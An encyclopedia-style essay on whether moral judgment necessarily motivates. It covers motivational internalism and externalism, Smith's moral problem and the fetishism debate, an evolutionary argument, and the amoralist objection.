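# Motivational Internalism and Externalism: Does Judging an Act Right Move an Agent to Do It?

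## What do internalists and externalists disagree about?

Motivational internalism and motivational externalism are rival views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether any of them are true. They disagree about how judging that one ought to do something is connected to being motivated to do it. Suppose Ruth and Tom both conclude that they ought to give to a charity collecting for famine relief. Ruth feels some motivation to give, though she is short of money this month and may well not do so. Tom feels none. He is not depressed or distracted, he has not changed his mind, and he still says that he ought to give. An internalist will reply that something in this description must be wrong, most likely that Tom does not really hold the judgment he professes. An externalist can accept that Tom holds the judgment and happens not to care.

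This scene adapts one from the philosopher Michael Smith. Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, show why Tom's staying in his chair seems to need explaining. It would puzzle nobody if all we knew was that he believed his money could help the charity's work, or that he judged giving to be good etiquette. But if he judges that he *ought* to give, we expect him to be moved to do so. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about where the expectation comes from.

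### The two claims

Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, give a simple version of internalism, which amounts to this:

- **Motivational internalism:** necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it.
- **Motivational externalism:** there is no such necessary link. Someone could judge that she morally ought to do something and have no motivation whatever to do it.

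Most externalists hold that a moral judgment moves a person only with the help of something else, usually a desire. It might be a desire to do what is right, sympathy for the hungry, or concern for what the neighbours think.

Internalists claim that moral judgment necessarily motivates, and they have usually meant this as a conceptual truth: a state of mind that left a person entirely unmoved would not count as a moral judgment, much as a married man does not count as a bachelor. So even a finding that everyone alive feels some pull towards what they judge right would not establish internalism, since an externalist can accept the finding and attribute it to human nature. David Brink, an externalist, takes a similar view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) summarises it, he holds that the link is a contingent fact about our psychology, but that it may rest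 on something as deep and common as sympathy and so be widespread and predictable. A single coherent description of someone who makes a moral judgment and stays unmoved would refute the simple version of internalism, even if no such person has ever existed. This is why the amoralist, a character who makes sincere moral judgments and is wholly indifferent to them, appears so often in this literature.

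"Judges" refers to a state of mind, not to saying certain words. A convicted man who tells the court remorsefully that he did wrong, hoping for a shorter sentence, may have said it without judging it, and in that case his indifference is not evidence against either view. This is why many statements of internalism include the word "sincerely". The person must also have actually reached the judgment, since someone who only wonders whether she ought to give up meat need not feel any motivation to do so. Finally, the judgment must concern what the person herself ought to do and, strictly speaking, she must think it in the first person. Jane could believe that Jane ought to apologise without realising that she is Jane, and nobody would expect that belief to move her in the way that "I ought to apologise" would.

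The phrase "at least some motivation" makes internalism much weaker than it may sound. Ruth can keep her money because the rent is due, or out of weakness of will, and still fit the view. Faraci and McPherson contrast it with a far stronger thesis, which they find in Allan Gibbard: whoever genuinely judges that she ought to do something, and is of one mind about it, will try to do it. That looks implausible because it rules out weakness of will. A drawback of the weaker claim is that it is hard to test against behaviour, since an internalist can always answer an apparent counterexample by saying that the motivation is there but too faint for anyone to notice. Many internalists now also restrict the claim to people who are, for instance, practically rational or psychologically normal, a position called conditional internalism.

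### Two other disputes with the same name

Philosophers use "internalism" for several other theses in ethics, and two of them invite confusion with this one.

Reasons internalism, most closely associated with Bernard Williams, is a view about what reasons people have. According to Williams, a person has a reason to do something only if she could be motivated to do it, and this depends on what she already cares about, her "motivational set". Motivational internalists and externalists disagree about whether Tom really judges that he ought to give, whereas Williams asks whether Tom has any reason to give, whatever he judges. If nothing Tom cares about would lead him, on reflection, to give, then on Williams's view he has no reason to. A motivational externalist can accept or reject that conclusion.

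Reasons internalism also has different stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) sets out the problem that has made it so contentious. Suppose an act is wrong for someone only if he has a reason not to do it, and he has such a reason only if not doing it would serve some desire of his. Then whether it was wrong for Hitler to order genocide depends on what Hitler wanted, which few people will accept. This puzzle is about what makes acts wrong, and it would arise even if nobody had ever made a moral judgment.

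The other thesis is that moral properties themselves have the power to motivate. J. L. Mackie attributed it to Plato, who held that the Forms, including the Form of the Good, are eternal and exist outside any mind. On Mackie's reading, anyone who knows the Good knows from it what to do and cannot help doing it, whatever their other inclinations, which is why Plato was willing to trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. Mackie thought that objective values would have to be like this, with what he called "to-be-pursuedness" somehow built into them, but that nothing in the world is. Since ordinary moral judgments presuppose such values, he concluded that they are all false, a position known as the error theory.

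In Mackie's picture, goodness itself motivates anyone who knows it. Motivational internalism attributes the motivation to the judgment, so it applies equally to mistaken judgments. On this view, a man who wrongly thinks he ought to avenge an insult would feel some motivation to do so, even though revenge has no goodness for him to recognize. Mackie's version is also far stronger, because it holds that the motive overrides every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected that claim. Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them, does not require properties with this power. A realist can hold that someone might see a moral truth clearly and still fail to act on it because of weak will or very low spirits.

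### Belief, desire and the Humean theory

The dispute became one of the most debated topics in metaethics because it bears on what sort of mental state a moral judgment is, though so far it may look like a dispute about how to use the word "judgment". Understanding its bearing on mental states requires distinguishing belief from desire.

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe supplied the standard illustration in 1957. As Faraci and McPherson retell it, a man goes round a grocery store with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may end up identical, but they serve different purposes. If the shopper's list includes butter and his cart does not, he should get some butter. If the detective's list includes butter and the cart does not, she should cross out the word. Beliefs are like the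 detective's list because they are supposed to match the world, and a belief that fails to match it is mistaken. Desires are like the shopper's list because a person has no reason to stop wanting something just because the world is not yet that way.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, every motive requires a desire, so belief alone never motivates. To be motivated to do one thing, a person must want to do some further thing and believe that the first is a way of doing it. A shopper who wants butter in his cart and believes that throwing it at the wall will get it there will throw it at the wall. So Tom's belief that his money would feed a hungry child cannot by itself move him to give. If his judgment that he ought to give is also just a belief, it cannot move him by itself either. The theory does not specify which desire he would need. Scholars dispute whether Hume himself held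 the theory.

Humeans argue that belief alone is not enough to motivate someone, partly because people respond differently to the same belief. Many people believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, but while some write a cheque to Oxfam, others feel no inclination to give. If belief were enough, Humeans say, they would all feel inclined to give. Opponents such as Russ Shafer-Landau answer that the people who do nothing may differ in their other beliefs, or may have competing motives that outweigh the moral one.

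A more ambitious argument relies on direction of fit. A moral belief that motivated by itself would apparently have to fit the world and also require the world to fit it, which looks incoherent. Margaret Little has replied that a single state can coherently have both directions of fit if they attach to different propositions. For example, it might be a belief that suffering ought to be relieved and also a desire that it be relieved. Such hybrids are called "besires". Little's reply answers the charge of contradiction but leaves open whether human minds contain any besires.

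Shafer-Landau has also tried to find ordinary cases in which belief, rather than desire, motivates action. A woman convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, though she has no such desire. She enrols in law school, finds the coursework uninteresting, discovers over a summer that she loves carpentry, and drops out. He argues that if she never wanted to be a lawyer, her mistaken belief that she did must have motivated her to enrol. A Humean will say that she did want to be a lawyer until she learned what studying law was like, or that she wanted all along to please her parents. These explanations are at least as natural as his. But a Humean can suggest some such desire for almost any action after the fact, so examples of this kind probably cannot settle the question for either side.

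### Three claims that cannot all be true

The pieces are now in place for the problem that gives the dispute its importance. Each of these claims is plausible taken alone:

- **Cognitivism:** moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false.
- **Internalism:** moral judgments necessarily motivate.
- **The Humean theory:** beliefs alone never motivate.

Smith built his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* around the apparent conflict between them. The argument depends on his claim, quoted by Strandberg (2024) in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, that beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so that having a given belief never guarantees having a given desire. Suppose Tom's judgment is a belief. By the Humean theory, it cannot move him unless he also has a suitable desire. Since he could have the belief without the desire, he could judge that he ought to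 give and have no motivation to do so, which internalism rules out.

Externalists can accept that all human beings happen to have a standing desire to do what they ought, and that their moral judgments therefore regularly motivate them. Faraci and McPherson ask why every *possible* judge should have this desire.

Noncognitivists reject the claim that moral judgments are beliefs. They hold that to judge that one ought to give is to have a desire-like attitude, which would explain why the judgment moves people. Many philosophers regard this as the best argument for noncognitivism, but Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, finds a gap in the way they usually state it. The internalist premise is about the concept of a moral judgment, while the premise about belief often reads as a psychological claim that beliefs do not in fact move people. Together, these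 premises do not show that a moral judgment *could not* be a belief, because they leave open the possibility of a mind whose beliefs did motivate. A noncognitivist who wants a conclusion about the concept must therefore defend the Humean theory as a conceptual truth too, which is harder.

Eggers also argues that noncognitivists need only a weaker claim than internalism. If moral judgments are even capable of motivating by themselves, and mere beliefs are not, then moral judgments are not mere beliefs. If he is right, a successful amoralist example would not refute noncognitivism, and much of philosophers' work on such examples was irrelevant.

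Externalists such as Brink, Peter Railton and Richard Boyd deny that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily linked. They can therefore treat moral judgments as beliefs about natural facts, true or false like any others, and leave the explanation of motivation to psychology.

Anti-Humeans, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, hold that belief can generate motivation. Some say that believing one ought to keep a promise motivates a person directly, while others say the belief first produces a desire, which then helps motivate the person. On either account, Tom's indifference suggests that he has not properly understood what he claims to know. Shafer-Landau rejects both the Humean theory and internalism. He holds that moral beliefs can motivate on their own but may fail to do so under extreme exhaustion or serious depression. Externalism therefore does not depend on the Humean theory,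 although most externalists accept both.

Smith tried to keep all three claims by qualifying internalism. On his version, whoever judges an act right either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational. In Strandberg's reconstruction, Smith reasons that if an act is right, there is a reason to do it, and that what we have reason to do is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. So when Tom judges that he ought to give, he believes that he would want to give if he were fully rational. If he does not want to, his desires conflict with his own belief about what he would rationally desire, and this incoherence makes him irrational. His judgment is still a belief, and he still needs a desire to move him to act.

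Strandberg doubts that coherence can support so much. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still describes the apparent inconsistency as the central organizing problem of metaethics, but he now thinks that his earlier book's way of reaching its theory of value fails, and he proposes another.

Jon Tresan has questioned whether the three claims conflict, using an analogy reported by Björklund and colleagues. A planet necessarily orbits a star because we don't call a body a "planet" unless it does, not because anything in the rock forces it to. Perhaps we likewise call a belief a *moral* judgment only when motivation accompanies it. The belief could then be unable to motivate on its own, as Humeans hold, the motivation could come from a separate desire, and internalism would still be true. Strandberg objects that this fits Smith's version of internalism badly. If the link between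 judgment and motivation holds only in rational people, one would expect the content of the judgment to explain why rationality makes the difference, and a habit of classification does not explain it.

Ragnar Francén, whom Strandberg cites on the same point, has argued for the converse, that externalism could be true even if moral judgments consist of attitudes that nobody can have without being motivated. For example, the concept of a moral judgment might not include motivation, even though the states that fit the concept in human beings turn out to be desires. If Tresan and Francén are both right, neither internalism nor externalism settles what moral judgments consist of, and the dispute loses much of its traditional importance for metaethics. It would still matter for predicting what someone will do once she has decided what is right.

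### The history, and what philosophers now think

Philosophers debated this question long before the modern labels appeared in the mid-twentieth century. On Mackie's reading, Plato thought that knowing the good was enough to produce good conduct. Hume argued in Book III of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, against rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, that morals "excite passions, and produce or prevent actions", that reason alone can do neither, and that moral rules are therefore not conclusions of reason. Eggers points out that Hume based the first of these claims on the common experience that duty often sways people, which does not establish a necessary connection. Kant disagreed with Hume about reason and held that recognizing a duty can move a person without any prior inclination. W. D. Falk drew the contrast between internalism and externalism in his essay "'Ought' and Motivation" in the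 late 1940s, and a 1958 essay by William Frankena brought the terms into wide use.

Philosophers remain almost evenly split. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* (2020), the results page for one question in a large survey of the profession, gives 1,429 respondents. Of these, 41.0 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39.3 percent externalism, while 11.7 percent were undecided and 6.3 percent thought the question too unclear to answer. Among departments comparable to those in an earlier survey, the lead has changed hands. Internalism was ahead there in 2009 by 34.9 percent to 29.8, and externalism in 2020 by 33.2 to 29.6. (These shares are lower partly because they count the people who said they did not know the issue well enough, about one in six in 2020.)

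The same survey asked separately about cognitivism, and 339 respondents favoured noncognitivism, while 586 favoured internalism. Even if all 339 were internalists, that leaves 247 internalists who did not favour noncognitivism. A large share of internalists therefore do not hold their view in order to support noncognitivism, the conclusion Hume's argument made famous.

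## Why think that moral judgment must motivate?

Internalists who aren't trying to defend noncognitivism need other grounds for their view. Most start from what we ordinarily expect of a person who has just decided what she ought to do.

### The caller at the door

In Smith's own version of the famine-relief story, a man sitting at home with a friend is unsure whether to give, and the friend convinces him that he should. Then the collector knocks on the door. Faraci and McPherson identify two claims Smith makes about the case. The first is that we expect the man to give. The second is that if he does not, only certain special explanations will satisfy us, such as second thoughts or weakness of will. We will not be satisfied to hear just that he still thinks he should give but isn't giving.

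Internalism accounts for both claims. If everybody tacitly knows that a person who judges that he ought to give has some motivation to give, that explains why we expect the man to reach for his wallet. Because the view requires only *some* motivation, it also allows for weakness of will when he doesn't.

R. M. Hare made a related point at the start of *The Language of Morals* (1952), that what a person does is generally a better guide to his moral views than what he says. Suppose a colleague tells everyone that it is wrong to fly for pleasure, but flies somewhere every other weekend and never seems uneasy about it. Most of us would judge his real view by his trips. Since we normally take people's word for what they think, we must be assuming that moral judgment and motivation are very closely connected if we let conduct outweigh their word here.

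Neither observation shows that moral judgment necessarily motivates. Both concern how we interpret one another, so they are most directly evidence of what we tacitly believe about moral judgments. Faraci and McPherson cite evidence from Eggers that these expectations are widespread, but people can share a false belief. And the belief may only be that moral judgment nearly always brings motivation. We also expect someone who has eaten nothing all day to want dinner, and if she doesn't, we look for a special explanation, such as illness or a hunger strike. But we don't infer that an empty stomach necessarily brings a wish to eat. The same reply applies to Hare's point. A limp may be better evidence of a sore foot than a stoical patient's word, but some people with sore feet walk normally.

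Svavarsdóttir (2001), answering critics of her own externalist view, writes that no externalist would deny that the connection between moral judgment and motivation is pervasive. Externalists only have to explain it differently, and Faraci and McPherson suggest that a mix of ordinary motives would be enough. The man on the sofa may pity the hungry, want to be able to justify himself to his friend, or want to keep thinking of himself as kind. People differ in which of these motives they have and how strongly they feel them, but a decent person has most of them, so at least one will very likely move him.

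The patchwork also fits cases in which we don't expect moral judgment to motivate. Faraci and McPherson report that vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced that they ought to be vegan but are not motivated to become vegan, and that the philosophers often take these people to be sincere. It is hard to feel much for distant animals, or to sense anything wrong in drinking milk, so the usual supporting motives are missing. If our expectations came from knowing that moral judgment always motivates, these people should puzzle us as much as the man who stays on the sofa.

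Internalists usually reply that the reluctant vegan has a motive too faint to notice, but this reply weakens the support they drew from the famine-relief case. In that case we expect the man to give, and a motive too faint to notice would be no reason to expect that. To explain the expectation, internalists have to add that people's moral motives are usually fairly strong, which is a fact about human psychology that externalists can use just as well.

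Jesse Prinz, whose argument Faraci and McPherson report, uses evidence about human beings to argue for a necessary link between moral judgment and motivation. Moral thinking goes with heightened emotion, inducing an emotion in people can change their moral judgments, and people whose emotions are unusual or deficient tend to make unusual moral judgments. Prinz infers that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes. If he is right, nobody could have the judgment without the attitude, just as nobody could have water without hydrogen. The form of the argument is sound, but it depends almost entirely on that inference, and the findings would be much the same if emotions merely caused moral judgments or regularly accompanied them.

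### The voter who changes sides

Smith has a more ambitious argument about what happens when people change their minds. Suppose Clara has always voted for the libertarian party and thinks it right to do so. A friend persuades her that it would be right to vote for the social democrats instead. If Clara is good and strong-willed, we expect her to lose her motivation to vote libertarian and become motivated to vote for the social democrats. Smith considers it a striking fact that motivation in such people reliably follows a change of moral judgment, and he asks whether internalism or externalism can explain it.

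Internalists have a simple explanation for why a person's motivation changes when her moral judgment does. Judging it right to vote for the social democrats brings with it a motivation to do so, at least in anyone who is practically rational. Externalists cannot give this explanation, so they must name a desire that would make a good person's motives change with her judgments.

The obvious candidate is a desire to do what is right, but that phrase is ambiguous. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, borrows an example from James Dreier, "Kalista desires to do what is right", which can mean either of two things:

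- **De re:** for each act that is in fact right, Kalista wants to do that act. She wants to visit her sick friend and to return the money she borrowed. She need not think of either as "the right thing".
- **De dicto:** Kalista has a single standing desire to do whatever is right. She can have it when she has no idea what the right thing is, or has the wrong idea.

The difference is one of logical scope. Write R(a) for "act a is right", K(a) for "Kalista does a", and D[...] for "Kalista desires that ...". Then the two readings are:

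- **De re:** for every act a, if R(a), then D[K(a)].
- **De dicto:** D[for every act a, if R(a), then K(a)].

In the de dicto version, the word "right" is part of what Kalista wants. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, illustrates the same ambiguity with W. V. Quine's sentence "I want a sloop". The speaker may want a particular boat in the harbour, or she may want to own some sloop or other. Lillehammer also makes Smith's argument more precise. Clara's two opinions about how to vote cannot both have been correct, so if she wanted to do the right thing both before and after the conversation, "right" must mean what she *believes* to be right.

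A de re desire, the first candidate, does not explain why Clara's motivation would follow her change of judgment. Before the conversation she wanted to vote libertarian, perhaps because she cares about personal liberty, and her desire was for that vote. Now she judges the vote wrong. But on the externalist's own account, a change of judgment need not change what anyone wants, so she might still want to vote libertarian. Her old desire gives us no reason to expect a new desire to vote for the social democrats. Saying that Clara wants each thing she comes to believe right only restates the fact that needed explaining.

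A de dicto desire does explain the change. Clara has wanted all along to do whatever is right. While she believed that this meant voting libertarian, she wanted to vote libertarian; once she believes that it means voting for the social democrats, she wants that instead. In a passage that Galvão (2022) quotes in *Motivação Moral*, Smith describes the voter as losing one derived desire and acquiring another, while her basic concern to do what is right stays the same. The poorer families whom the social democrats would help, for example, matter to her only because helping them turns out to be right.

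Smith finds this a poor description of a good person. Good people care directly about honesty, the well-being of their children and friends, justice, and people getting what they deserve. He calls caring only about doing what one believes right "a fetish or moral vice". He compares it with Bernard Williams's case of a man who can rescue only one of two people, one of whom is his wife. Williams says that if the man needs to think not only that she is his wife but also that morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many".

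Carbonell illustrates the complaint with a comparison. If the United States switched overnight to driving on the left, a sensible driver would switch too, and nobody would think less of her for not caring about the left side of the road for its own sake. But if she then hit an animal and stopped to help it without caring about it for its own sake, she would lack a concern we expect her to have.

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

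1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgment, her motivation reliably changes to match.
2. If externalism is true, only a de dicto desire to do what is right can explain this.
3. Good people care directly about the particular things that are right, and their concern for these things does not derive from a de dicto desire.
4. So externalism gives a false picture of good people, and we should reject it.

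### Is it a fetish to want to do what is right?

Much of the criticism targets the third step. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argued that Smith's defence of his internalist principle fails. Carbonell quotes his short answer to the charge of fetishism, which is that a good person could have the de dicto desire along with many direct ones, such as a desire for the good of those she loves. Svavarsdóttir made the same reply at greater length in a 1999 article. As Wallace (2001) summarizes it, externalists can credit good people with direct concern for honesty, fairness and other people's welfare as freely as internalists can. Svavarsdóttir's externalist holds that good people desire to be moral, but need not claim that this is all they want.

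On this view, even Williams's husband is easier to defend. Carbonell suggests that his love for his wife may have been enough to move him to rescue her, and that he consulted the general principle out of extra care. In some versions of the story, his wife ought to want him to consult it. For example, if he could reach her only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he should think beyond "it's my wife".

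Smith can retreat to the narrower charge that, on the externalist's account, Clara's *new* desire to vote for the social democrats is still derivative when she first acquires it, whatever else she cares about. Lillehammer's cases address this charge. He notices that Williams's husband never changes his mind, so the example is little help in understanding people who do. He then imagines a man who has always thought morality undemanding and comes to believe that it requires him to sacrifice everything, perhaps even his life. The man has no direct desire to do this, but he makes the sacrifice because he has a standing desire to do what is right, and it would be odd to call him a fetishist for that.

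In another of Lillehammer's cases, a father discovers that his son is a murderer. The son will get away with it if the father says nothing, and will go to the gas chamber if the father tells the police. The father judges that he ought to tell them, and does so. Lillehammer asks why a good man should have to want, directly and for its own sake, to send his son to his death. Smith could fairly answer that the direct concern he has in mind is for justice or for the victim. But a father might care about both and still not be moved enough to report his son, and it seems no discredit to him if he also needs a wish to do the right thing. The same wish helps a woman who has grown tired of her husband and is for the moment indifferent to his feelings. She meets somebody charming at a party but goes home because she judges that an affair would be wrong.

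Carbonell thinks that a delay in acquiring direct concern can even be to a person's credit. A devoted painter might become convinced that morality requires him to give up his art and spend his time and money on other things. His love of painting is tied to years of habit and skill and to his sense of who he is. If it vanished the moment he accepted an argument, we might wonder how devoted he had been. A de dicto desire lets him act on his new judgment before his other feelings have adjusted to it. Svavarsdóttir expects that a good person's feelings will adjust, so that a desire he first had as a way of being moral comes to motivate him on its own. She admits that she would hesitate to hold someone up as a moral ideal if his feelings never adjusted.

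A person who is uncertain of her duty needs the de dicto desire for another reason. Carbonell's example is a voter who has to decide on raising the minimum wage and learns that economists who care about the poor disagree about it. She has no direct desire to vote either way, but she reads and asks questions because she wants to vote rightly. I think a direct concern for the poor would explain her efforts about as well, since she mostly lacks economic information. That explanation fails where the uncertainty is itself moral. Suppose she cannot decide whether she owes more to her ageing mother or to strangers in much greater need. She may care directly about all of them, and for that reason her direct concerns do not tell her what to do. She keeps thinking because she wants to do what is right.

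Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, adds two cases. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on dietitians to tell her what that is. No one would call her a health fetishist for lacking a personal attachment to leafy vegetables, and the attachment could harm her if she started taking warfarin, a blood thinner that the vitamin K in them interferes with. The comparison is of limited use because friends and children mind why people look after them, and Haley's case involves no one who could mind her motive. Bosco's other case is closer to Smith's own. Sean, like Clara, comes to believe that he should vote for the social democrats. The libertarians would be better for his finances, but he decides that doing right matters more and votes accordingly. His motive derives from a desire to do what is right, and it is hard to see any vice in it.

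Sean's vote might still deserve less praise than the vote of someone who cared directly about what the social democrats would do. Nomy Arpaly holds that an act earns moral praise only if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, and Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, describes the charge of fetishism as a popular argument for such views. But Smith's case against externalism requires more than this, because an externalist can agree that a derivative motive is sometimes second best, provided that good people sometimes need one.

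Another worry is that a desire to do whatever is right is only as good as its owner's moral beliefs. Someone who has it and thinks it right to beat up homeless people will want to beat them up. This is true, but internalists can't easily press the objection, because on Smith's principle a person who judges that morality requires something monstrous is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Lillehammer gives the example of a man who comes to think it morally required to drown handicapped children at birth, and denies that this man would be irrational if the judgment didn't motivate him. He suggests that being moved by one's moral judgments no matter what they are is another kind of fetish.

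### Other explanations of the change

Externalists have also attacked the second step of Smith's argument, the claim that they have no alternative to a de dicto desire. Copp proposed that a good person might simply have a disposition to want something for its own sake when she comes to believe that it is right. Dreier developed this idea into a character he called morally suggestible and, as Bosco explains, then improved on it. The disposition seems to help only someone who has already reached a moral belief, and it fails when a person is morally uncertain. Dreier therefore prefers a second-order desire to *want* to do what is right. When Clara comes to think that she should vote for the social democrats, this desire leads her to form a new, independent desire to vote for them. Dreier calls the second-order desire "maieutic", from the Greek for midwifery, because it produces other desires.

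Smith would say that someone who wants to have the right desires is just as self-absorbed as someone who wants to do the right thing. Dreier answers that nobody can reasonably object to a wish to be moved by the features that make acts right. *Motivational Internalism and The Second-Order Desire Explanation* (2021) raises a different objection, that Dreier's model turns into a form of internalism. It argues that having the second-order desire makes a person's desires more unified, so rationality requires her to have it, and every rational person will then have some motivation to follow her moral judgments. This objection depends on rationality requiring the desire, so an externalist who thinks that a perfectly rational person could lack it has no reason to give up the model.

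Lillehammer questions whether the reliable change needs a deep explanation. Smith claims only that motivation follows judgment in people who are good and strong-willed, but we *call* people good and strong-willed only if they tend to be moved by what they judge right. If Clara's new moral opinions repeatedly made no difference to what she wanted, we would stop describing her in this way. On this reply, Smith's striking fact is close to true by definition and reflects the meaning of "good" more than the nature of moral judgment. The fact is less certain without the restriction to good people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copp doubts whether people in general are as reliably moved by their moral judgments as philosophers suppose.

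These replies seem to me enough to show that the fetishism argument does not refute externalism. Wallace accepts most of Svavarsdóttir's answer to Smith but thinks her account is incomplete. If moral motivation comes from a desire that some people happen to have and others lack, it looks optional, like a taste for clams. Yet a virtuous person, Wallace argues, thinks that an act's being right counts in favour of doing it, rather than finding herself inexplicably drawn to acts that happen to be right. Svavarsdóttir agrees that her account is incomplete, but denies that it makes the desire optional in any troubling sense. Someone may have the desire to be moral only contingently, and it may still be true that she ought to have it. Similarly, it is contingent whether people draw the conclusions that follow from their beliefs, but we criticize them when they don't. This seems right, and it means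 that Wallace's complaint is about what justifies moral motivation, which an account of its causes was never likely to settle.

### An argument from evolution

Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, offers a more recent argument based on natural selection, which starts from the advantages of being able to think about what one ought to do. A group might hunt by finding animals, chasing them to a certain place and releasing traps. Finding the animals takes a long time and chasing them is hard work, so everyone would rather release the traps. If the hunters can discuss who ought to do what, and their judgments then move them to do it, they will eat. On such grounds, Suikkanen assumes that the capacity to make judgments that shape motivation is an adaptation, and asks what psychological mechanism probably underlies it.

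He considers three possibilities. A judgment that one ought to do something might consist partly of the motivation to do it. Or the judgment might be a separate state that directly causes the motivation in anyone who generally tends to make her attitudes cohere. Or it might cause the motivation only with the help of another, more specific state, such as a de dicto desire to do what one ought, Dreier's second-order desire or Copp's disposition.

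Suikkanen chooses between direct and indirect causes with a method borrowed from the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Some marine bacteria must avoid oxygen to survive. They could do this with an oxygen detector or, as some organisms do, by following the earth's magnetic field down to deeper water, which usually has less oxygen. If deeper water always had less oxygen, the two mechanisms could be equally reliable. When it doesn't, the bacterium with the oxygen detector does better. Other things being equal, then, selection is more likely to favour the direct mechanism.

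Suikkanen identifies two ways an indirect link between judgment and motivation could fail. Suppose you have scraped your neighbour's car and judge that you should tell her, though telling her will cost you money and make her angry. If your judgment works through a standing desire to do what you should, that desire must be strong enough to overcome your reluctance. For the mechanism to be reliable, nearly everyone must also have such a desire and keep it at full strength throughout life. Natural selection seldom produces desires like that; even the desires for food and sex come and go.

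The person must also connect the judgment with the desire, and people are good at keeping inconvenient thoughts apart. A shopkeeper may know that most businesses whose sales have fallen for three months will fail, and that her own sales have, yet never conclude that her business will probably fail. Similarly, someone could keep the thought that he should confess apart from his general wish to do what he should. A judgment that produced motivation directly would avoid this failure.

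By this reasoning, the most reliable design would be a judgment that already contained the motivation. Suikkanen rejects this design because people in a deep depression seem to keep making moral judgments after they lose the motivation to act on them. He concludes that we probably evolved to make judgments that cause motivation directly.

The argument is weaker than the analogy with bacteria suggests. The general tendency towards coherence has to explain much of what the externalist explains by a special desire, and it too must be strong enough to get you to your neighbour's door. Suikkanen allows that it sometimes fails, and claims only that it will fail less often. He also relies on group selection, the idea that selection can favour traits because they help whole groups to survive. He acknowledges that this idea is controversial, but thinks the argument could do without it. Selection also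 often favours a back-up, as with our two kidneys. Suikkanen accepts that we may therefore have evolved both the direct mechanism and the desires that externalists describe, in which case both would contribute to the reliable link that Smith set out to explain.

If the argument succeeds, it supports the claim that in people disposed to coherence, judging that one ought to do something tends to cause some motivation to do it. That is much weaker than the claim that anyone who makes the judgment must be motivated. Suikkanen thinks this causal power may belong to the concepts we use in such judgments, but an externalist could accept the whole evolutionary story as a description of how humans happen to work. The story also concerns judgments about what one should do in general, since Suikkanen explicitly sets aside specifically moral concepts. A man might judge that morality requires him to own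 up about the car, but that all things considered he should keep quiet. The mechanism that made his ancestors good hunters would then move him to keep quiet, and the moral judgment might not move him at all.

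## Can someone sincerely judge an act wrong and not care at all?

A man who judges that morality requires him to own up about the car, but feels no pull to do so, is close to the amoralist, the figure externalists rely on for their main argument. In *The indifference argument*, Zangwill (2006) calls the appeal to this kind of indifference the "master argument" against internalism.

### Why one possible case would be enough

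David Brink gave the argument its best-known form in 1989. As Ferreira (2025), in *O debate sobre motivação no realismo moral naturalista não reducionista*, presents it, Brink asks us to imagine someone who has complete command of moral language, agrees that some acts are right and others wrong, and shrugs. He does not have to produce such a person. Let J(x) mean that x judges that she morally ought to do a certain act, and M(x) that x has at least some motivation to do it. Then:

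- **Simple internalism:** necessarily, for every x, if J(x), then M(x).
- **The possibility of an amoralist:** possibly, there is an x such that J(x) and not M(x).

Each claim is the denial of the other, so anyone who accepts that an amoralist is possible has already rejected simple internalism.

Internalists can still question whether conceiving of an amoralist shows that one is possible. If internalism is a claim about what moral words mean, a story about an amoralist is good evidence against it when competent speakers notice no contradiction. But Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2015), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, mention another kind of internalist, who thinks it is an empirical fact that the basic psychological function of moral judgments is to motivate. A person who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, though such water is impossible. Similarly,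 we may be able to conceive of amoralists only because we know too little about moral judgment. Brink's argument therefore works best against the conceptual claim, which is the one most internalists have defended.

### Patrick, who agrees and doesn't care

*Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, by Bromwich, retells an example of an amoralist from Svavarsdóttir's 1999 article. Virginia has endangered her social standing by helping a stranger who faced political persecution, because she thought it was right. Later she meets Patrick, who could do the same with no apparent risk. She appeals to his compassion, and he replies wearily that he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers' troubles. She then tells him that he is morally obliged to help and that the injustice is enormous. He readily agrees, but can't be bothered. When she points out how little he would have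 to give up, he says that isn't really the issue, and he never shows any regret.

Svavarsdóttir treats Patrick's conduct as behaviour to be explained. He may not think he is obliged to help, he may think so but have a motive too weak to show, or he may think so and have no motive to help at all. Internalists have to rule out the last explanation however much evidence there is for it. Svavarsdóttir holds that anyone who rules out an explanation that is not obviously false or defective must give an argument for doing so. Internalists can't just reply that the concept of moral judgment rules it out, because that is the point in dispute.

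Bromwich replies with the example of Patrick's twin sister, Patricia. Virginia tells Patricia that she is obliged to help, and Patricia agrees and is moved to help. According to Bromwich, internalists can accept that a separate desire to be moral contributed to Patricia's motivation, whereas externalists have to rule out the internalist explanation that her judgment necessarily moved her. So the burden of proof in this example falls on the externalist, and Svavarsdóttir placed it on the internalist only because she chose Patrick as her example.

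The two cases are less alike than this suggests. An externalist can allow that Patricia's judgment moved her without help from any desire. John Skorupski (2001), who rejects internalism in his comment on Svavarsdóttir's article, thinks moral judgments quite often move people in this way. An externalist has to hold only that someone *could* make Patricia's judgment and stay unmoved, and Patricia's own conduct is no evidence about that either way.

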